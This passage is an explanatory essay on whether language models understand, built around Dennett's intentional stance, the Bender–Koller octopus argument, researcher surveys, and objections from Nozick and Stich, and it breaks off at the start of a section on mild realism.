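# The Intentional Stance and Whether Language Models Understand

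## What do people disagree about when they ask whether language models understand?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) proposed it as an account of how people predict one another's behavior every day, and he extended it to animals and machines. Since chatbots became common, people have talked about them in this way too, saying that a chatbot "thought" the meeting was on Tuesday or "wants" more detail. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such remarks are true, or true enough. Others think they are mistaken because chatbots have no thoughts at all. People usually describe this disagreement as being about whether language models understand what they read and write.

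### How a chatbot is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Engineers train it on text instead of writing the rules of English into it, adjusting the weights slightly after each example to reduce its errors. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might follow, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". To generate text, the trained network adds a likely token to the sequence, uses the longer sequence as its new input, and repeats.

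Almost all current models use a design called the transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list through attention, a mechanism that mixes in information from other tokens and gives more weight to the relevant ones. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate attention in *The Philosophy of Language Models* with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where it lets the network add information from "class" to the numbers for "it".

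Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a model on text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues any passage plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. In post-training, the developers train it further on sample requests paired with good responses. People then rank its answers, and the developers adjust its weights towards the answers those people prefer, usually for being helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A chatbot is the finished model together with its conversational interface.

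The remark that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" describes one part of its training. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from that remark that the system lacks some ability. This inference ignores post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system now does. Rejecting the inference does not show that models understand anything, but it does mean that describing their training cannot settle the question.

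### Content, folk psychology and behaving as if

The belief that a shop closes at six is about the shop and its closing time, and it is true or false depending on when the shop closes. Philosophers call what a belief, a desire or a sentence is about its content. They call the property of being about something intentionality, a technical term that has nothing to do with acting on purpose. A printed sentence has content, unlike a puddle, but perhaps only because people write and read it. One disagreement about language models is whether their internal states, or the sentences they produce, have content in their own right or only because readers interpret them as having it.

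Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. A sceptical paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), gives the example of a woman named Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She takes "Jackson Heights" to mean a neighbourhood in Queens, and recalls that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue goes to West 4th Street, which is near the university. She wants to give an honest answer, so she gives directions. If she lacked any one of those beliefs, or the desire, her reply would be harder to explain.

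A chatbot could print the same directions, but according to the paper it would produce them quite differently. The network computes a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process, and if it has any implicit beliefs at all, the paper says, they are about correlations between tokens, not about trains. Much of the dispute is over whether this account is right. As the example shows, the dispute can arise because two speakers can produce the same words and possibly have nothing else in common.

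People have known for decades that they are easily convinced a machine understands them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, and users believed that it understood them. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe the "Eliza effect" as the human tendency to attribute understanding to machines that show even the faintest hint of humanlike language. Philosophers have used imaginary cases to argue that even fluent conversation may not show understanding. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that looks up each of its replies in a database of all possible conversations. It would talk as intelligently as anyone, but most people who hear of it feel that it understands nothing.

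Real language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. For anyone who shares the feeling that Blockhead doesn't understand, the example supports the weaker claim that excellent conversation does not guarantee understanding.

### The octopus

The best-known case against understanding in language models is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). It defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding an expression *e* means recovering the intent *i*. Intents concern things outside language, such as a bank account or a window the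 speaker wants open. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text has no way to learn the relation, because its training data contains expressions but no intents.

In their well-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and telegraph each other over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the things they discuss, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies very accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

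Small talk goes well, since O's replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O does not know what coconuts or ropes are. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because she finds the meaning in the reply herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O cannot offer anything useful. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

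The story contains two claims that are easily confused. The first is that O's messages have no meaning for O, however well they satisfy A. The second is that a system like O will eventually give itself away. Six years later, that prediction looks much weaker as a guide to chatbots. Millière and Buckner say current models can converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by text alone.

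Bender and Koller can fairly reply that they wrote only about systems trained purely to predict strings of text. They allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that mark how pieces of text relate to each other. They say something similar about computer code. A collection of programs may include tests that pair inputs with outputs, and a learner that could interpret those tests would have partial grounding, their word for a link between language and something beyond it. A chatbot trained on human rankings, and often on images too, is no longer a pure case of O. This protects their argument from the success of chatbots, but it also means the argument no longer shows that those chatbots understand nothing.

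The bear example therefore doesn't support the claim about meaning, which depends heavily on how meaning is defined. If meaning is a link to communicative intents, it seems impossible to learn from text alone. Some philosophers locate meaning elsewhere, for instance in the relations between concepts. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither can be linked to a clear object in the world. On that view, text is rich evidence about meaning because people use those concepts when they write.

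### The argument from what models can do

Andy Masley disagrees with the octopus argument. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, published on 30 September, Masley (2026) claims that current models have the qualities that real thinking and understanding require. He does not claim that models are conscious or have minds like ours, and he says that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. In his view, a model can think without doing all the thinking that people do, just as he can think without thinking like Einstein.

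In one of his arguments, he imagines taking Astra or Opus 5.5, models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September 2026, back to 1960. He says serious people would exclaim that these machines could think and understood the words they used. He is probably right about the reaction, but it is weak evidence that the models understand because, as sceptics will point out, the Eliza effect would produce the same delighted first impression.

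Masley's argument is stronger when he explains why the choice of words matters. People who deny that a model can "really think" usually go on to infer that it will discover nothing new, that it cannot plan and so is not especially dangerous, or that it will fail whenever it must extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. These predictions can turn out false. Masley therefore holds that anthropomorphic language, which applies human characteristics to something non-human, is bad where it implies abilities that the system lacks, and that avoiding it is equally bad where doing so implies that the system lacks abilities it has.

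A sceptic can accept all of that rule and still reply that "understand" refers to more than a set of abilities. Masley answers that most leading theories of the mind favour his view, or at least make it likely enough to take seriously. That argument is about theories of the mind, so further achievements by the models will not settle it.

### How researchers divide

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. They asked whether respondents agreed with a deliberately modest statement, that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people whose answers Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Answers also varied by region, which has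 little to do with evidence, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe.

Michael and colleagues did not define "understand". They asked people to answer in whatever sense they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. Agreement that a model could understand rose to 67% for models that also learn from images and other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some of those who thought a text-trained model could understand doubted that a written test would show it.

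The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete responses from 303 researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), which mostly asked about the word "intelligent". About 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent. Around 56% of students agreed, while 77% of senior researchers did not. Only 36% of respondents selected language understanding from a checklist of things that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since the even split of 2022.

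Opinion may well have moved, but this survey cannot show by how much. The earlier question was about what a text-only model could achieve in principle, while the later one asked what existing chatbots are missing. Respondents who left an item unticked also didn't necessarily think chatbots had it, since 47% did not tick "embodiment" even though ChatGPT has no body. And people answered the survey before the models Masley has in mind existed.

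### Why more test results have not ended the dispute

Better models and a few spectacular failures have not settled the disagreement between sceptics and enthusiasts, and an older episode helps to explain why. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument, for instance that felons should be allowed to vote and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The model must then choose whether the argument fits with the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT, a Google model from 2018, came close to human scores. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the right answer. When they rewrote the items to remove this clue, BERT's performance dropped to roughly that of random guessing.

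People can agree about BERT but disagree about the general lesson. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that for very large models *any* test may contain statistical patterns, too subtle for people to notice, that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If so, a sceptic never has to accept a high score as evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller had already made a similar argument about machine translation. They wrote that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as the best systems, this would seem to contradict them, but the conclusion to draw might be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

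The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026, over the word "intelligence". In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI systems already have general intelligence. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises their argument, they weigh the evidence in tiers, much as people do when judging one another. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the leading models have reached both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. His objection does not depend on disputing the medals. He argues that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, and that his opponents mistake ever better approximations of intelligence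 for intelligence itself.

Failures can also be interpreted either way. When a model solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version, sceptics conclude that it solved the original by matching patterns. Defenders answer that irrelevant details affect human reasoning too. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report experiments in which language models showed the same bias.

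One proposal is to judge understanding by how models produce their answers rather than by the answers themselves. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes a researcher named Vafa, who equates understanding with having a consistent "world model", roughly an internal picture of how things are and how they fit together. This definition gives scientists something definite to look for, but not everyone accepts it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model without satisfactory internal representations may lack understanding on accounts that require them, which leaves open whether those accounts are right. People in the debate therefore have not agreed on what new findings would be evidence of.

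Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations spurious if, at an enormous scale, they gave a model abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) goes further and replaces the question of whether a model has a mind with the questions of which tasks it can reliably perform and what kinds of agency people implicitly credit it with.

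Two people could agree about everything a chatbot will do, including how it will answer each question and which rewordings will cause it to make mistakes. They could trust it with the same jobs and still disagree about whether it understands. It is hard to name an observation that would settle the matter. Dennett's idea looks attractive in such a case. If treating the chatbot as an agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behavior better than any other available description, then perhaps there is nothing left to find out.

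## What is the intentional stance, and when does it make something a believer?

Dennett (1971) explains his idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player would trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to do it, and Dennett calls the job "pointless and herculean". People mostly take the physical stance towards computers when something is wrong, because neither of the other stances lets them predict a breakdown. For example, they might predict that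 a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

Taking the design stance means ignoring the physical details and assuming that each part does its job. A player with a copy of the program could predict the computer's move by working through the instructions by hand, as long as nothing was broken. People do the same with an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the time set on its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

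According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which assumes only that a machine works as its designers meant it to. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, which also assumes that the machine is well designed.

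These predictions depend on the knowledge and goals the player attributes to the computer. For example, its best move may be different if it has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead. The method can fail if the program has a flaw, if no single move is best, or if the player is worse at chess than the computer. It is still useful when it doesn't identify a single move, because only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

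Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. Someone who refuses on principle to take the intentional stance towards the computer isn't making a mistake, but will probably lose the game.

### The recipe

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) generalizes the player's method. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the predictor expects it to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

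Suppose a player leaves a knight where the computer could take it, but the computer would eventually lose a rook if it did. The computer has information about every piece on the board, so it ought to believe that the capture would lose the rook. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep the rook. So the player predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone.

Outside chess, it is less obvious which beliefs a thing ought to have. Dennett's rule is to attribute to it all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If people saw a man watch someone load a gun, they would not accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But they would not expect him to know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in the room, although he could easily have counted them. People also attribute basic desires to one another, such as desires for survival,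 food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with desires for whatever the person believes to be the best means to those ends.

Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Similarly, the predictor begins by assuming that the believer is perfectly rational and "revises downward as circumstances dictate".

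Language lets people attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could work out from a man's needs alone that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelet with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. According to Dennett, speech can also make desires look more precise than they were. A customer asked exactly how many baked beans he wanted would have to name a number he had never had in mind. Dennett concludes that it is misleading to imagine beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. This warning applies with some force to chatbots, since nearly all the evidence about them is verbal.

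### When prediction is enough for belief

The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals. Dennett also applies it to clams, which keep their grip until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed, and to some varieties of apple tree, which are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path.

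Some of these remarks are obviously metaphors, which raises the question of which things really have beliefs and which are just handy to treat as if they did. In 1971 Dennett avoided this question. *Intentional Systems* defines an intentional system as one whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the definition leaves open whether it really has any. A doubter could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions.

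Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the much stronger claim that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, such a system has a particular belief if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief.

Dennett's account of belief draws on two views. On the first, whether Jones believes something is like whether he has caught a virus, a fact inside him about which outsiders make educated guesses. On the second, it is like whether Jones has style, and the answer depends partly on who is asking. Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that people can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and can confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts behavior.

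An obvious objection, which Dennett raises himself, is that this makes everything a believer. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilized world, and wants above all to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will stay put.

Dennett rules the lectern out because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do.

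This limit creates a difficulty, because whether a method is practical depends on who is using it. Someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it useful to think that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer, while an engineer understands the device without that idea. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable for a thing to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer one's. He replies that anyone is free to take the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

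That reply makes belief independent of the observer, but it also weakens the case for excluding the thermostat, because the stance does work on thermostats, even if engineers have little need for it. Dennett accepts this and counts thermostats as believers, at the very bottom of the scale. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, which would save him from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Under this rule, we could attribute beliefs and desires only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A mouse may run, hide or freeze, and we can unify these responses by saying that it wants to avoid the cat. A thermostat would presumably fail the test, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

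### How much a thermostat believes

Counting a thermostat as a believer does not require crediting it with thoughts about heating. Dennett first supposes that it can believe the room is too cold or too hot and the boiler is on or off, but then objects that this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we should say it can believe that some quantity is too high or too low and that it should do a certain thing to change it. This description predicts every click of the switch as well as one that mentions rooms and boilers.

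Dennett then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people and an ear to hear their complaints. It learns enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job, such as controlling a train, without rebuilding it. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett says that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room only at this point.

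Real belief doesn't suddenly begin at some point between a thermostat and a person. The differences between them are of degree, but they are enormous, and Dennett warns that understanding a simple intentional system tells us very little about how a complex one works inside. The thermostat example also shows that a successful prediction doesn't justify every belief mentioned in making it. Someone can correctly predict the thermostat's next click by saying that it "wants us to be comfortable," but the prediction doesn't depend on the thermostat having any idea of comfort.

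### The Martian who knows only physics

Dennett reports a further objection, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, to the claim that belief is objective. In Nozick's example, Martians are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If belief depends on the usefulness of the intentional stance, people seem not to be believers from the Martians' point of view.

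Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he or countless other people could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have gone on in exactly the same way. Someone who doesn't see this is like someone who can describe one spark plug perfectly without realising that very different devices would fit the same socket and do the same job.

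He adds a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone and say, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She then asks the caller to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating such things as how the driver will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

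Dennett points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with a human is already treating that human as having beliefs, so it is hard to see how the Martian could overlook everyone else's beliefs. Dennett concludes that beings who observe, theorize and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves.

A defender of Nozick could reply that the Martians can calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, and would find the same effect on the market. They therefore have all the facts about what would follow from what, and merely don't group them as people do. To call that a failure, Dennett needs to show that the grouping exists in the world and is not just a habit of human observers.

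### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991) makes that case in *Real Patterns* with simple pictures. Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, which produces five black bars. It then adds random noise that changes some of the dots. In some frames the bars are nearly perfect, and in others badly speckled. One frame has so much noise that nobody can see the bars.

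To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett considers how someone could send a frame to another person. The crudest way is a bit map, which takes 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot. If the frame contains a pattern, the sender can use a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, repeat" followed by a list of the exceptions. Dennett borrows this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description shorter than the series can reproduce it exactly. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

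Dennett does not work out the savings, but they are easy to calculate if the noise flips each dot independently with probability *p*. The obvious method is to list the positions of the flipped dots. This is surprisingly wasteful, because it takes 10 bits to pick out one position among 900. With 10% noise there are about 90 flipped dots, so the list is about 900 bits long and saves nothing. A better code uses short signals for common events and longer signals for rare ones. In the best possible code, an event with probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the average cost per dot is

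H(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

At 10% noise, a flipped dot takes about 3.32 bits to encode and an unflipped one about 0.152. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits per dot, which comes to 422 bits for the whole frame.

| Share of flipped dots | Bits per dot | Bits for 900 dots | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 422 | 478 |
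| 25% | 0.811 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | none |

The message also has to state the rule about black and white dots, which adds a small fixed number of bits. At 50% noise this makes the message slightly longer than the bit map, so by this test the frame contains no bars, even though the same program produced it. At 45% the saving is only about 6 bits, probably less than it takes to state the rule. For a frame a hundred times as large with the same noise, the saving would be about 650 bits, enough to make the pattern worth describing. This may help explain why Dennett requires an intentional system to be predictable "voluminously" as well as reliably, since a faint regularity in a few observations is hard to tell from an accident.

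The test doesn't always pick out a single pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has discovered some order in what Jones calls noise. He makes fewer mistakes but takes much longer to work out each bet. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting at least as rich by making more bets with less effort, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on how much a person loses through errors and how much effort they can put in.

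He then returns to chess, this time in a world with trivial physics, John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every future state of the grid with certainty.

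Some small groups of cells drift across the grid, and others absorb whatever runs into them. In principle these pieces are enough to build a general-purpose computer, though a self-reproducing version would cover about ten trillion cells. Such a computer could play chess. Most people would see only a haze of flickering dots, but someone who knew what it was could predict a later arrangement of the dots by thinking about White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine in the middle of a game. Like the Martian, someone who knows only the rule for the cells could in principle predict everything that will happen without noticing the chess game.

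### Mild realism and instrumentalism

Instrumentalists about belief hold that talk of beliefs and desires is a useful tool that describes no real states. Dennett sometimes sounded like one. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes an early passage in which Dennett gave beliefs the role of "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues for mild realism, his name for a position between instrumentalism and full realism. On this view, beliefs are real patterns in behavior, visible only from the intentional stance.

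The two views disagree about what makes a successful attribution correct. An instrumentalist can say only that it gave the right prediction. A mild realist says it succeeded because the behavior really has a structure that allows a shorter description, and people can be wrong about whether it does. Dennett compares folk psychology with astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns and agree with each other about them, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others".

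Mild realism is also weaker than the view of Jerry Fodor, who held that each belief is a structure in the brain, something like a sentence in an inner language. Dennett thinks the evidence is overwhelming that people's behavior shows the pattern that folk psychology describes. He treats the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it as a separate scientific hypothesis. He considers some version of that hypothesis probable, but thinks people would still have beliefs if it turned out to be false.

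Suppose that Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella instead of a row of dots. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, including about whether she will kill herself. Over the years, they are right about equally often. Dennett accepts that, on this view, there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really hers. If Ella kills herself, Brown's prediction is right, but Jones may reasonably count his mistake as one of the errors he had allowed for, as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. Someone who thinks that a belief is a definite state of the brain will find this very hard to accept.

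*Really Real Patterns* (2022) notes that it remains unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes measuring how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really present, a short program should be able to work out the interpretation. An interpretation that needed a long list of special cases would presumably count as contrived, however well it fitted.

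*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), notes from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy that predate the publication of Dennett's paper, treat vagueness as less of a problem. They suggest that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition that covers every possible case needlessly destroys these concepts. If so, having no answer about Ella is no worse than having no exact boundary for many other useful concepts.

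Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, argues that Dennett's own reactions count against Dennett's view. Dennett had raised the possibility of discovering that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians operated by remote control, and he agreed that this would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief includes more than predictability. A defender of Dennett could answer that the best predictions would now come from the beliefs and desires of the Martian operators. That answer works for puppets, but it is less helpful against imaginary machines that only look up their replies, because they have no operators.

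### People make mistakes

Stich's main objection is to the assumption of rationality. An ideally rational agent never contradicts itself and believes everything that follows from its beliefs. No person is like that, so Stich argues that the theory cannot account for many of the things people ordinarily say about one another. He imagines an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. We might say that he made an error in a calculation, or that he could see an asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity mattered, and forgot to allow for it. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense for an ideally rational agent.

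In 1971 Dennett described what people do when a prediction fails. They first look for something the person did not know or want, supposing, for example, that he did not hear or does not speak English. They give up on his rationality and move to the design stance only in extreme cases, as asylum staff might with a very disturbed patient. Stich says that this is wrong. When the boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or is cheating him.

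Dennett first answers that rationality is only a starting point, which predictors revise downward. *Intentional Systems* shows how this could work for a creature that reasons correctly about some subjects and not others. The predictor credits it with a separate rule for each subject where it reasons well, instead of one general rule of logic. But each such repair makes the predictions more cumbersome and uncertain, until it is better to switch to the design stance.

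Dennett also accepts that people predict each other's mistakes. A chess player may say, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." In a footnote quoted by Stich, Dennett calls such predictions "loose-jointed" guesses from experience of human weakness, and says that anyone who found rigorous support for them would end up restating them from the design or physical stance. He later gave this knowledge more credit, but insisted that people add it to a framework that still rests on what it would be rational to believe and want. He was reluctant to build a fixed allowance for error into the theory itself, because he thought that would be like adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

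This is a fair defence of the recipe as a method. Almost everything about the boy follows from it, including that he wants to sell lemonade, knows that customers expect change and tries to give it. One extra fact about his arithmetic explains the missing two cents. It is a weaker defence of the strong claim about belief. Dennett defines a person's beliefs by the most predictive interpretation, which in the boy's case includes a mistake in adding up. If an interpretation may include mistakes whenever they improve its predictions, then rationality is a useful first guess about people, but it's not clear why it should also be part of what belief is.

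Dennett also defends it by arguing that evolution designed people to believe what they ought to believe. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which are sometimes false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs and may live longer because of them. Stich also doubts that anyone knows what an agent "ought" to believe in cases harder than chess. Should Descartes have believed his own theory that vortices move the planets? Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food there?

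Stich proposes that when people attribute beliefs, they compare others with themselves instead of with an ideal. On his view, saying that someone believes something means that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert it. This explains why a mistake in a sum causes no trouble, while bizarre reasoning leaves people unsure what the reasoner believes. The less something's errors resemble our own, the harder it is to attribute beliefs to it. The number of errors matters more in Dennett's account, because even familiar mistakes reduce the predictive advantage that justifies taking the intentional stance.

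## How could predictive usefulness settle whether a model understands?

Dennett made his strong claim about belief decades before ChatGPT. Several writers have since used it, or something close to it, to argue that there is little point in asking whether language models really understand. Spelled out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in many different situations, the system has the beliefs, desires and other mental states that the best predictions attribute to it.
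2. The intentional stance predicts language models in this way, and the best predictions attribute understanding to them.
3. There is no further fact about whether a system understands, beyond how well such attributions predict what it does.

If all three are true, once we know which description of a model is useful, there is nothing left to find out about whether it *really* understands.

Step 2 depends on evidence, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the data inconclusive when they tested language models against interpretationism, the view behind step 1. Even if step 2 is true, the conclusion does not follow from steps 1 and 2.

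### Answering a question and dissolving it

In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds a view like step 1 in Dennett and in the philosopher Donald Davidson. He illustrates it with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealized human who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires.

Suppose the Ideal Interpreter studies a chatbot and concludes that it understands the word "alibi". According to step 1, the chatbot does understand it. If the interpreter had found that some other description predicted the chatbot better, an interpretationist would have to say that the chatbot does not understand the word. Either way, the question has an answer, and interpretationism provides a way to look for it.

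Dissolving a question is different from answering it. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out. Astronomers already agreed about Pluto's orbit and roughly how big it was, so anyone who knew this and still wondered whether Pluto was a planet was wondering how to use a word. Astronomers had to measure Pluto's mass, though, and early estimates were badly wrong. Step 1 treats understanding like Pluto's mass, as something we can measure, in this case by successful prediction.

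A defender might answer that step 3 dissolves the question of whether the model understands, since it rules out any further fact. But combined with step 1, step 3 only makes the answer complete. Someone who thinks that heat is the motion of molecules also denies any further fact about heat, and still thinks that the kettle is either hot or not. Likewise, someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 should say that the model understands and that sceptics are mistaken, not that the sceptics have merely chosen a less convenient description.

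### What the instrumentalist has to assume

Instrumentalism dissolves the question. If talk of beliefs is a tool that describes no real states, then asking whether a model understands is only asking whether it helps to say so, and the answer may vary from task to task.

On this reading, step 1 becomes trivial. It says only that if attributing understanding to a system predicts its behavior well, the attribution is useful. The whole argument then depends on step 3, which realists about mental content deny. They think understanding also depends on something else, such as the system's inner states or causal history. An instrumentalist who simply asserts that there is nothing else gives them no reason to change their minds.

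Instrumentalism can also dissolve the question of whether models understand only by dissolving it for people too. If the view covers only machines, then people really have beliefs, while attributing beliefs to models is only a convenient description, which is what sceptics already claim. If it covers people as well, then models are in the same position as people, but nobody has beliefs in the sense realists care about, and few people can believe this about themselves.

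This may explain why the argument seems persuasive at first. A reader can easily take step 1 as a claim about real states, which makes predictive success seem important, and then take step 3 as a denial that such states exist. The conclusion follows only if the same interpretation is used throughout.

### Is mild realism a stable middle?

Mild realism seems to avoid both problems because it would make understanding a real pattern in the model's behavior that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

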